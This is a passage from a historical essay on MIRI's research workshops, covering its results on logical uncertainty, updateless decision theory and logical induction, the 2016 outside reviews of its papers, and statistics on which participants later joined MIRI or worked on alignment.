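4. D is therefore false, which means that its limiting probability is 1.
5. The denial of D is true but has probability 0. Written out in full, it states that for every date and every bound below 1, there is a later date on which the estimate reaches the bound.

A probability of zero is a bad mistake for a system that learns from evidence, because no evidence can raise it. Probabilities are supposed to let a reasoner be unsure about what it cannot prove, but here it would be certain of something false. Some failures of this kind are harmless, like the system's tiny error about the liar sentence in the November 2012 result, but there could be many others. Herreshoff suggested drawing only "for all n" statements, which meets the good part of the requirement but leaves some complicated statements neither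 true nor false.

### Hahn's 90 per cent problem

In December Christiano pointed out a second weakness in Demski's prior, and Jeremy Hahn of Harvard wrote it up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics*. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) contains a short version. Suppose an AI learns that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property Q, and has no other information about which ones do. It should then assign a probability of 0.9 that an arbitrarily chosen number in that range has the property, such as the last hundred digits of the integer part of 7^7^7^7 × π. Demski's prior assigns about 0.5.

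The number has a short description, so the random process is likely to reach it early. So many other numbers remain at that stage that either answer fits the 90 per cent rule, and the process picks each answer half the time. It has to make up the difference later, with the numbers that have no short description.

Some readers thought Hahn had made a mistake, and one of them gave a smaller example. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of the statements a, b and c is true. If one tries all combinations of truth values and discards those that break the rule, each statement has a probability of one third. Hahn answered that the probabilities depend on when the process draws the rule itself. Suppose it draws a first, then the rule, then b, then c. Even after the worlds that break the rule are discarded, a is true in half of those that remain, because the process settled a before it reached the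 rule. b and c are each true in only a quarter.

Another reader argued that the prior would usually favour a simple pattern that explained the 90 per cent, such as "Q holds for numbers not divisible by 10", and would then predict well. This is a fair defence when there is a pattern, but the same reader conceded that without one, the probabilities for numbers with short descriptions might still be too close to one half.

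### September: formalising updateless decision theory

At the September workshop, participants tried to put Wei Dai's updateless decision theory into exact mathematical form. The counterfactual mugging is a standard example of the problems the theory is meant to handle. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so under the usual theories you should refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

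In Dai's first attempt to formalise this, the agent picks the best single action for its present situation, which can go wrong. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets which it chose, learns that it is on its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again, because red will probably earn $5 and green will probably earn nothing. In Dai's second version, the agent picks its whole policy at once and chooses green both times.

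Both versions also require a way to work out what would happen if the agent did something it will not do. Fallenstein's December report on the "5-and-10 problem" deals with this difficulty. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and decides by proving what each choice leads to. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that found a proof of this statement would take the $5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the fact that a proof would make the statement true can be enough for such a proof to exist.

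### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

In September, MIRI reported some progress on the formalisation and a new test case called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1 million if a good predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory is based only on what an action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what was predicted, so it recommends taking only the second box.

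In the new problem, the second box shows a large number, and a bank will pay you $1 million if the number is prime. Omega chose a prime if it expected you to take only the second box, and a composite number if it expected you to take both. Omega's prediction is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A lottery has also drawn a number at random and pays you $2 million if that number is composite, whichever boxes you take. By coincidence, the two numbers are the same. You don't have time to work out whether the number is prime.

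Causal decision theory still advises taking both boxes, for the extra $1,000. This time evidential decision theory agrees. Someone who takes both is probably looking at a composite number, and on average can expect

0.999 × $2,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $2,000,000

Someone who takes only the second box is probably looking at a prime and can expect

0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

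But the lottery drew its number at random, and the choice has no influence on it. When people who take both boxes see a match, the lottery number is almost always composite because Omega almost always shows them composite numbers. Their choice affects which draws match, but not how many draws win. An updateless agent compares the policies before any numbers appear. The lottery is worth the same under both, but always taking one box earns an average of $999,000 from Omega's game, and always taking both earns $2,000. The agent therefore takes one box, even after it has seen the matching numbers.

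The problem is useful because both standard theories fail it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes the aim as a simple rule that does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory where a choice is only a symptom of something else. He says his 2015 paper with Fallenstein gives an answer. But the whole argument depends on the assumption that people should judge policies from the standpoint they had before learning what they now know, which a causal decision theorist would reject.

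### The seven December reports

MIRI published these seven reports from the December workshop:

- Hahn, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics*: the 90 per cent problem.
- Yudkowsky, *The Procrastination Paradox*: the button.
- Fallenstein, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*: Christiano and Fallenstein's chain.
- Stiennon, *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*: why circular definitions have one solution.
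- Fallenstein, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*: the two banknotes, for agents that build successors.
- Fallenstein, *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*: the cost of one version of the κ method.
- Soares, *Fallenstein's Monster*: another of Fallenstein's constructions for self-trust.

John Baez, the mathematician who had discussed the first workshop's draft online, wrote two blog posts introducing the week through its two main themes, the Löbian obstacle and learning from evidence in mathematics. Fallenstein sensibly suggested that people read Baez before the reports, which are only a few pages each and assume a good deal of logic.

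### Reflective oracles and logical induction

The three lines of work became part of MIRI's official programme. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has separate headings for decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", their name for self-trust.

Fallenstein, Christiano and Jessica Taylor, who had all been at the April workshop, published a paper on reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability above 0.3?", even when the program consults the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly 0.3, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions. The idea grew out of the probabilistic logic of November 2012, which relied on the same freedom when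 a probability is exactly at the threshold.

The oracles helped with an old difficulty in game theory. Players who learn about each other must start by giving some probability to the strategy the other is using. But a player who plans against every strategy on a list usually ends up with a strategy too complicated to be on it. With a reflective oracle, players can reason about others who are as complicated as they are. In 2016 Taylor, Fallenstein and Jan Leike, who had attended the Oxford workshop, used these oracles to construct a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to its own members. The oracles did not remove the procrastination paradox. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a series of agents that use one may be certain that somebody will press the button and still never press it.

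Logical induction, from 2016, is the most substantial result of this work. Its algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if somebody proves the statement. Simulated traders look for patterns in the prices, and the algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for far-off digits, a trader could keep selling these shares for unlimited profit. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to work out the digits.

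Soares explains that logical induction came from an attempt to combine two weaker results. One method respected logical relations, for example by never giving two incompatible statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. The other learned frequencies, such as how often a 7 occurs in π. The simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible. Much the same conflict appears in Hahn's report, where Demski's prior handled the logic but got the frequency wrong. Logical induction is consistent with Sawin's theorem because a logical inductor doesn't learn every true "for all n" statement. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its probability stays strictly between 0 and 1.

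Three of the five authors had been at the 2012–2014 workshops: Critch in April and July 2013, Taylor in April 2013, and Soares in December 2013 and May 2014. The other two, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, came later. Garrabrant, the first author, attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015, so invitations to mathematicians still brought in important people after the original seven workshops.

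### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to review three of MIRI's recent papers. A programme officer's email lists the advisers as "Chris, Dario, Jacob, Paul". The last three are almost certainly Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, so at least two of the reviewers had been to the workshops.

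One of the papers came directly from the work on self-trust. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, another participant in the Oxford workshop, had put a version of parametric polymorphism into HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. The outside reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a program that updates itself. They also did not seem to have built a proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

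The internal reviewers respected the mathematics but mostly doubted that it mattered. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research". This reviewer expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so they might never meet the Löbian obstacle. Even for an AI that relied on proofs, the reviewer saw easier solutions, such as giving it enough extra axioms for a long but finite line of successors. The other internal reviewer rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety research and thought developers would probably have to test whether their systems reason reliably.

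Soares agreed with some of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic, and that MIRI did not want to build an AI out of theorem provers. He said logic was the best tool mathematicians had for talking about what programs do. He accepted that a finite line of successors helps in a sense, but compared the Löbian obstacle to a symptom that MIRI was studying to understand the disease. He argued that if an AI's rules of thumb approximate a method that cannot work, they will probably not work well either.

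The other two papers were forerunners of logical induction. One outside reviewer liked the general area but thought the authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". An internal reviewer objected that the results described what an algorithm does given unlimited time, and wanted to know whether existing systems behave reasonably. The reviewer's preferred model for safety research was work on Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had corrected this with a simple change. Soares answered that machine-learning researchers would do such work anyway.

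Soares had told Open Philanthropy in advance that, among other predictions, he would be quite surprised if anyone found more than typos in the paper on learning frequencies. A reviewer then found several gaps in its main proof, but thought they could be fixed. Soares admitted that the proof was a bit lax, and Taylor published clarifications. Soares also agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone, and said their value lay in the combination, which was about to appear as logical induction. The reviewers had judged the two papers without it, so their verdict on this line of work came a little too early.

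The reviewers were right about what kind of AI was coming, but Soares had expected it too. They disagreed about whether people can make such systems safe without a theory of how they reason, which is still an open question. They also disagreed about whether basic research could lead AI developers to build something easier to understand. That looks much less likely now, since AI has advanced a long way without any such change.

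### The work in 2025

Research on these problems continued after the workshops, though few people work on them. Demski later joined MIRI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey, presents self-trust, logical uncertainty and decision theory as parts of one difficulty, which is that an agent is part of the world it reasons about and has to fit its model of that world, including itself, inside itself.

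*Understanding Trust* returns to tiling with updateless agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, who attended two of that year's workshops, had pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had not shown that probabilistic agents trust their successors. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using Dai's second version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. The proof takes a few lines, because an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance could have chosen the modified behaviour then. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for the same reason, since one agent never has to trust another that it cannot predict. The result therefore does not provide what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for.

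Dai's first version is more realistic because the agent decides one thing at a time, but its proof needs a further assumption that rules out traps like the red and green buttons. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it more or less assumes that the agent considers its own decisions good. They then try to replace it with weaker assumptions about how the agent reasons. They describe all their results as sketches, and say that theorems of this kind are still far from yielding much practical advice on AI safety.

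## Whom the institute hired

Demski was one of seven workshop participants who later joined MIRI's research staff. The seven were about a fifth of the 34 participants from outside the institute, and most of them started at least two years after their first visit. The visiting fellows' programme produced fewer researchers, but one fellow became the institute's executive director within months.

### A job paid for by readers

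Luke Muehlhauser was a visiting fellow in 2011. The programme had ended in its old form that March, but the institute still used the title. LessWrong readers knew his posts, and he taught at that summer's Boot Camp. He was also collecting data on the mini-camp. Some participants had sent him photographs of themselves from before and after the fashion classes, and he planned to ask people in the street which look they preferred, without telling them which was which. One reader asked why they had to wait for the evidence if he didn't, after he wrote that the mini-camp seemed to have been a success by all qualitative measures.

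In August the institute asked LessWrong's readers to fund a full-time job for Luke Muehlhauser. It wanted an energetic writer who knew cognitive science and could speak to popular audiences. Donors could show their support for hiring him by writing a message such as "Yay for Luke!" on the cheque or by telling Louie Helm, a former fellow. Supporters were matching all donations until the end of the month, and the drive had raised $31,000 of its $125,000 target. The institute hired Muehlhauser, and he became its executive director before the end of the year.

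This was an odd way to fill a post, but probably a fairly good one, because the staff had watched Muehlhauser work for months and the people who would pay his salary had read his posts. The institute had been looking for a populariser, but he soon led it from public outreach to mathematics, a change that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 2013.

Muehlhauser left at the end of May 2015 for a research post at GiveWell, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had been questioning the institute since 2011. In his farewell to supporters, Muehlhauser wrote that he was as enthusiastic as ever about MIRI's work and would keep giving it money and advice.

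Few other fellows are on record as joining the staff. Helm was working on the institute's fundraising by August 2011. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists Nick Tarleton, who had defended coherent extrapolated volition in 2010, among the research staff hired in 2017. Kaj Sotala, who had kept Yudkowsky company while he wrote, became a paid research associate in 2015. Research associates worked for MIRI from other institutions. Sotala wrote papers on how an AI might learn concepts and human values. Without a full list of fellows, nobody can calculate what share the institute hired.

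### The first two researchers

In April 2013 the staff doubted they could afford to hire any mathematicians that year. Then a new donor, Jed McCaleb, gave about $525,000 in the digital currency Ripple. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that this gift had let the research programme grow sooner than he had planned.

In March 2014, when the institute was about fourteen years old, it announced at a gathering that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as full-time researchers (MIRI, 2014). Neither was there, because Fallenstein was in Britain and Soares was in Seattle. The speaker told long-time followers that they could mark that month on their timelines as when "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team".

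Fallenstein was the obvious choice, having attended four workshops and contributed to the work on cooperating programs and to several approaches to self-trust. Soares had attended only one workshop, but MIRI said he had shown there that he could help in a variety of ways, including writing. MIRI had good reason to value this, having struggled for years to finish its papers. In October 2016, when MIRI (2016) answered questions from the public, its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, said it was giving priority to researchers who could write well and quickly.

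### Seven hires in four years

MIRI's workshop lists give each participant's affiliation but are unreliable on when people joined the staff. The May 2014 list still places Soares at Google and Fallenstein at the University of Bristol, a month after both had joined. The starting dates below therefore come from staff announcements and annual reviews. The later lists are more useful for departures, which MIRI seldom dated.

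| Person | First workshop | Joined the staff | Delay in months | Role | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 | 4 | Research fellow, then executive director, then president | Still there in March 2026 |
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | April 2014 | 12 | Research fellow | Later than November 2016 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | March 2015 | 23 | Research fellow | Between April and July 2017 |
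| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | August 2015 | 28 | Research fellow | Between April and July 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | September 2015 | 29 | Research fellow | Between November 2016 and November 2017 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012 | April 2017 | 53 | Research fellow | Not known |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | Between May and July 2017 | 46 to 48 | Research fellow | Probably 2024 |

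The institute hired seven of the 34, or 21 per cent, after a median delay of 28 months. By the end of 2015 it had hired five, or 15 per cent of the 34.

The 28-month delay may reflect practical constraints rather than indecision at MIRI. Muehlhauser admitted that the research team had grown more slowly in 2014 than he wanted, mostly because he had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. In the summer of 2015, 258 donors gave MIRI $629,123, and its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced Critch as the fifth research fellow. Demski had a doctorate to finish. According to MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016), he had accepted a post and was expected around the end of the year. He seems to have started only the following summer, when MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed him among four new full-time researchers.

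Perhaps Herreshoff should not count as someone the workshops discovered, since he had been one of the two men on Yudkowsky's team in 2011. He then spent five years as a software engineer at Google. When he joined, MIRI (2017) introduced him as one of its earliest research collaborators. Without him, the figure is six hires out of 33, or 18 per cent.

At least four of the others were also in the institute's circle before their first workshop. Critch had co-founded CFAR and taught at the 2012 camps, Fallenstein and LaVictoire had been writing about the institute's problems on LessWrong, and Soares read LessWrong and had worked through MIRI's course list. The workshops were therefore better for testing people the institute could already have known about than for finding strangers.

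The dates of people's first workshops fit the same pattern. Eleven outsiders had attended by the end of April 2013, before the institute opened its application form, and it eventually hired five of them. It hired only two of the 23 who first came later. These numbers are small, and some of the later guests were established academics who were unlikely to move to a small nonprofit. Still, the form brought in about a dozen people who were new to the institute, and at most one of them, Demski, joined the staff.

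In 2012 Muehlhauser appealed for people who would turn down a job at a hedge fund or Google, and the institute went on to hire such people. Soares and Herreshoff left Google for MIRI, and Critch was a former trader at Jane Street, a firm that hires many mathematicians.

By the time most of these people started, the institute had largely stopped holding workshops of the old kind. It ran only one in 2014, partly so the researchers had time to write up results and partly to concentrate on recruiting. Hiring had been the workshops' first goal, but the institute was now working on the earlier stages of what Muehlhauser called a hiring funnel. It paid for local groups, known as MIRIx, where mathematicians and programmers could study its problems without travelling to Berkeley. By March 2015 there were 14 groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting.

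### The eighth hire, who probably never came

Mihály Bárász, the Google mathematician from the first workshop, was expected to be the eighth. In September 2015 MIRI announced that it was hiring him and Scott Garrabrant, who later led the work on logical induction, and that both would start that year. Garrabrant started in December. MIRI's *2015 in review*, published in July 2016, reported only that Bárász planned to join "at a future date", and in October 2016 Bourgon still described him as signed on.

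Bárász very probably never started. When MIRI hired Herreshoff and the mathematician Sam Eisenstat in the spring of 2017, it called them the beginning of its first wave of new research fellows since 2015, which rules out an earlier start for Bárász. Neither the July newsletter nor the annual review lists him among that year's new researchers.

A broader count would include people MIRI paid who did not join its staff. Stuart Armstrong and Ramana Kumar, who both attended the Oxford workshop, were paid research associates in 2015, as was Demski before his fellowship. On this count, nine of the 34 did paid research for MIRI at some point.

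### Nate Soares, from Google to director

Soares was a programmer at Google in Seattle when MIRI invited him to become a research associate. When he told LessWrong's readers about the invitation, one asked why he would work for MIRI when he could stay at Google and donate much of his salary. Mike Blume had faced a similar choice in 2010 and decided to earn money.

By 2014 the institute's position had changed. It had one full-time researcher at the start of the year and raised $1.24 million that year. Muehlhauser wrote that it had begun the year with several well-defined problems and very few people to work on them. Soares's donations might have paid for another researcher, but MIRI would still have had to find one.

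Soares received a job offer soon after the December 2013 workshop. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) reported that in his first year he had written a dozen papers, half of them as the main author, and attended six conferences. Six of the papers were for MIRI's technical agenda, which set out the problems the institute wanted solved. MIRI had prepared the agenda for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, brought together people concerned about advanced AI. Soares also wrote a study guide for newcomers, much like the course list that had prepared him for his own first workshop.

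On 1 June 2015, fourteen months after joining, Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director with the board's unanimous support. He had led a school robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a leadership job of this kind. The promotion took Soares, one of the institute's first two new researchers, off the research team, so although MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015, the team grew only from three to six.

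Soares tried to get back to research, and in April 2017 he handed most of the administration to Bourgon. In 2023 the two made the arrangement official, with Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president. Soares told MIRI's supporters that the change mostly confirmed how things already worked, that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Public awareness of AI had since created new political opportunities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

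### Why the researchers left

At the end of 2015 the research team consisted of Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and four people from the workshops: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch. In 2016 MIRI described a research fellowship as a full-time permanent post, comparable to a university faculty position. But by November 2017 at least three of the four from the workshops had left, each after roughly two years.

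Taylor had been leading a new programme called Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems. Most of MIRI's earlier work concerned idealised agents, but this programme studied how to make systems similar to existing AI pursue the right goals. LaVictoire had taken part in its workshops. The 2017 review reports, without giving names, that the programme's researchers moved on to other projects "on good terms". It adds that MIRI had reduced its work in this area because the problems seemed less tractable than its others.

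The July 2017 newsletter attributes the shift in MIRI's priorities to people arriving and leaving, while the review suggests that the institute had its own doubts about the programme. It is hard to tell whether the staff changes or the doubts came first, because a programme this small depends on whoever leads it.

The people who had started to work on machine learning were leaving at an unfortunate time. MIRI's staff had just concluded, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had thought and was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Steinhardt and Karnofsky had been urging the institute to work on such systems since 2013.

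Critch appears at the University of California, Berkeley, in the workshop list for November 2017. Fallenstein's name last appears with MIRI's in November 2016.

### From mathematics to public warnings

MIRI kept working on machine learning in 2017 and began several new lines of research that involved more programming. It kept most of the results private, partly to avoid helping anyone build advanced AI sooner. Its older research had required people with very similar taste in problems to the existing team, but MIRI thought it could use a wider range of mathematicians and engineers for the new work.

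Money was no longer the main constraint. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, about 42 per cent of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1 million. The departures were the largest reason it spent less than expected.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and did not try to expand the team working on agent foundations, MIRI's name for research on self-trust, logical uncertainty and decision theory.

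In 2023 the institute changed course again, telling supporters that technical research was no longer its top priority (MIRI, 2023). The following January it set out its new aims, the most important of which was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had come to think that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate where the majority leader asked each guest how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

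Lisa Thiergart, the research manager MIRI had hired that year, disagreed with the new order of priorities. She thought research was what the institute did best in the longer run, and that governments and AI companies needed strong technical arguments more than philosophical ones addressed to the public. A reader of the January announcement objected that MIRI had probably chosen its staff for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving alignment, and that lobbying takes different skills. The institute dealt with this mainly by building new teams for communication and for technical questions about regulation.

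MIRI dropped its agent foundations team in 2024 (MIRI 2024), and Demski, who worked in this field, probably left then. One reader began an open letter against the decision but abandoned it after talking to the researchers. The reader had come to think the researchers would do better in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had little hope for their work.

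Of the seven people MIRI hired from the workshops, only Soares is known to have still worked there in March 2026. A copy of the staff page that Longterm Wiki saved that month lists Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI with current methods.

The institute could now easily afford the mathematicians it once had to do without. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave it $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's gift alone was about sixteen times what the institute took in during 2009. But by January 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought people should attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence.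 They wanted humanity to first find ways of making people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave the problem to those smarter people.

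## How many participants stayed in alignment

At least 14 of the 34 outside participants in the research workshops later did paid work on alignment. MIRI hired seven of them, and the other seven worked mainly for universities, AI companies and other nonprofits. Four of the 14 are known to have held alignment research posts in 2026, and none of those four had joined MIRI's staff. These are minimum figures, because many participants' later careers are unknown.

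### What counts as alignment work

Alignment work here means paid research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or on detecting when they do not. Directing such research also counts. People who chose grants, worked in administration or campaigned politically appear below as doubtful cases because those are different jobs, though they may help just as much.

The definition leaves out unpaid work. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, attended a MIRI workshop on alignment in November 2017 as an independent researcher. He had contributed more to the subject than many people who were paid to work on it, but the definition counts him only if he was paid too.

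People who study similar problems for other reasons do not count either, so a logician who isn't thinking about AI is excluded even if MIRI can use the result. In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. The philosopher John Rawls wrote about ideas close to coherent extrapolated volition in 1971, and work on cooperation between similar players went back to at least 1966.

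This count treats training chatbots on people's judgements as alignment work, though not everyone would agree. When Christiano described the state of alignment research in 2026, a reader objected that most of it was just reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The reader thought that models behaved much as they would if their makers had wanted only useful skills. Christiano thought such methods were more likely to help than the reader did. Excluding this work would lower the count to 13 by removing Nisan Stiennon, who has no other alignment work on record.

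### Three counts

The table shows how many people worked on alignment at any time after their first workshop, exactly five years after it, and in late 2026. The six people in the fourth column are academics who, as far as is known, stayed in their own fields.

| When | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | In other fields | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time after the first workshop | 14 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
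| Five years after it | 6 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Late 2026 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 23 |

A record of a job someone held in 2015 does not show what that person is doing now, so the drop from 14 to 4 does not mean that ten people left.

Of the 34 people, 41 per cent clearly worked on alignment at some point, or 47 per cent if the two doubtful cases are included. Without the 12 unknown cases, the figures rise to 64 and 73 per cent of the remaining 22. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because people who work on alignment publish papers and mention the subject in their biographies, which makes them easier to find.

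After five years, 18 per cent of participants were clearly still in alignment, or 29 per cent if doubtful cases are included. For late 2026, the figures are 12 and 15 per cent. Excluding people whose status is unknown raises them to 38 and 63 per cent after five years, and 36 and 45 per cent in 2026, but these 2026 figures are based on only 11 people.

These are the 16 clear or doubtful cases:

| Person | Any time after | Five years after | Late 2026 |
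|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jan Leike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Hilton | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Stuart Armstrong | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Andrew Critch | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Abram Demski | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Benja Fallenstein | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
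| Ramana Kumar | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nisan Stiennon | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jessica Taylor | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Daniel Dewey | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |

Soares was still MIRI's president in March 2026, but by then the institute was mainly campaigning for a halt to AI development. Herreshoff joined MIRI seven months before his five-year date and was probably still there on that date. Steinhardt was finishing a doctorate on robust machine learning at his five-year date, and that work only partly concerned an AI's goals. The pages listing Leike's and Steinhardt's current posts are undated, so either man could have moved since.

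According to MIRI's lists, 17 of the 34 returned to a MIRI workshop between 2015 and 2017. Twelve of those 17 clearly went on to do alignment work, compared with two of the 17 who did not return. Returning was therefore a fairly good predictor of later alignment work, though partly because MIRI's own staff attended its workshops. It would have missed Steinhardt, who never returned and now runs a research organisation.

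### Paul Christiano

Christiano attended five of the seven workshops, as many as anyone except Yudkowsky. By October 2013 he was a MIRI research associate, but he never joined the staff. He finished a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley, ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He later became technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which evaluated advanced models, and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano lists himself as ARC's executive director and as an adviser to that center.

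In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. That November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as the head of ARC (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

In November 2017, on the weekend that fell five years after the first workshop, MIRI brought ten people to Berkeley to compare its research with that of Christiano, who had been a doctoral student in 2012. Six of the ten had been at the original workshops: Christiano, Critch, Dai, Demski, Stuhlmüller and Taylor. MIRI's researchers had been discussing Christiano's work a year earlier, including HCH, his idea of an imaginary person who can consult copies of themself, each of whom can consult further copies.

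In his current work at ARC, Christiano wants to explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, in enough detail to predict its behaviour in new situations. He compares this with how mathematicians predict how common prime numbers are. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so they know without testing any numbers that about one in 230 is prime around 10^100. No such calculation exists for a large language model, so a developer who wants to know how often it solves a type of problem has to run it and count.

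The plan can work only if everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, and if finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. Christiano thinks the first condition is very likely to hold and gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6.

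This work at ARC is perhaps the closest that any participant's later research comes to the workshops' mathematics. A program's output is fixed before anyone runs it, so predicting it is a case of logical uncertainty. Demski's prior and logical induction cover mathematical statements in general, whereas ARC needs good estimates for one enormous calculation. ARC's approach may not have come from the workshops, though, since physicists and number theorists have long made such estimates independently of MIRI.

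### Others MIRI did not hire

**Jan Leike** was at the University of Freiburg when he came to the Oxford workshop in November 2013. By June 2015 he was at the Australian National University, where he earned a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning. In 2016 he worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on reflective oracles, which was MIRI's kind of mathematics, before he turned to experiments. He was an alignment researcher at DeepMind, then joined OpenAI, where he helped develop ChatGPT and align GPT-4, and co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to align AI much more capable than people. He now co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. He most wants to work out how to train AI to follow people's intentions on tasks that people find difficult to judge.

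**Jacob Hilton** took longer to move into alignment work. He was at Oxford in 2013, and by his second MIRI workshop in May 2015 he was at the University of Leeds, where he earned a doctorate in set theory. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile published by the AI safety fellowship MATS, describes his later work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, on how performance grows with size, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. He became executive director of ARC and stayed on as vice-president of research when Christiano, who had also come to MIRI's workshops as a student, returned to run it.

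**Jacob Steinhardt** criticised the institute's choice of problems at length in 2013 and 2014. The Hertz Foundation's former-fellow profile, *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, describes him as an associate professor at Berkeley and as co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. SCAI's conference biography, *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), adds that he was a research scientist at OpenAI and helped organise workshops and reading groups on alignment. Transluce's work is close to what he recommended to Muehlhauser in January 2014.

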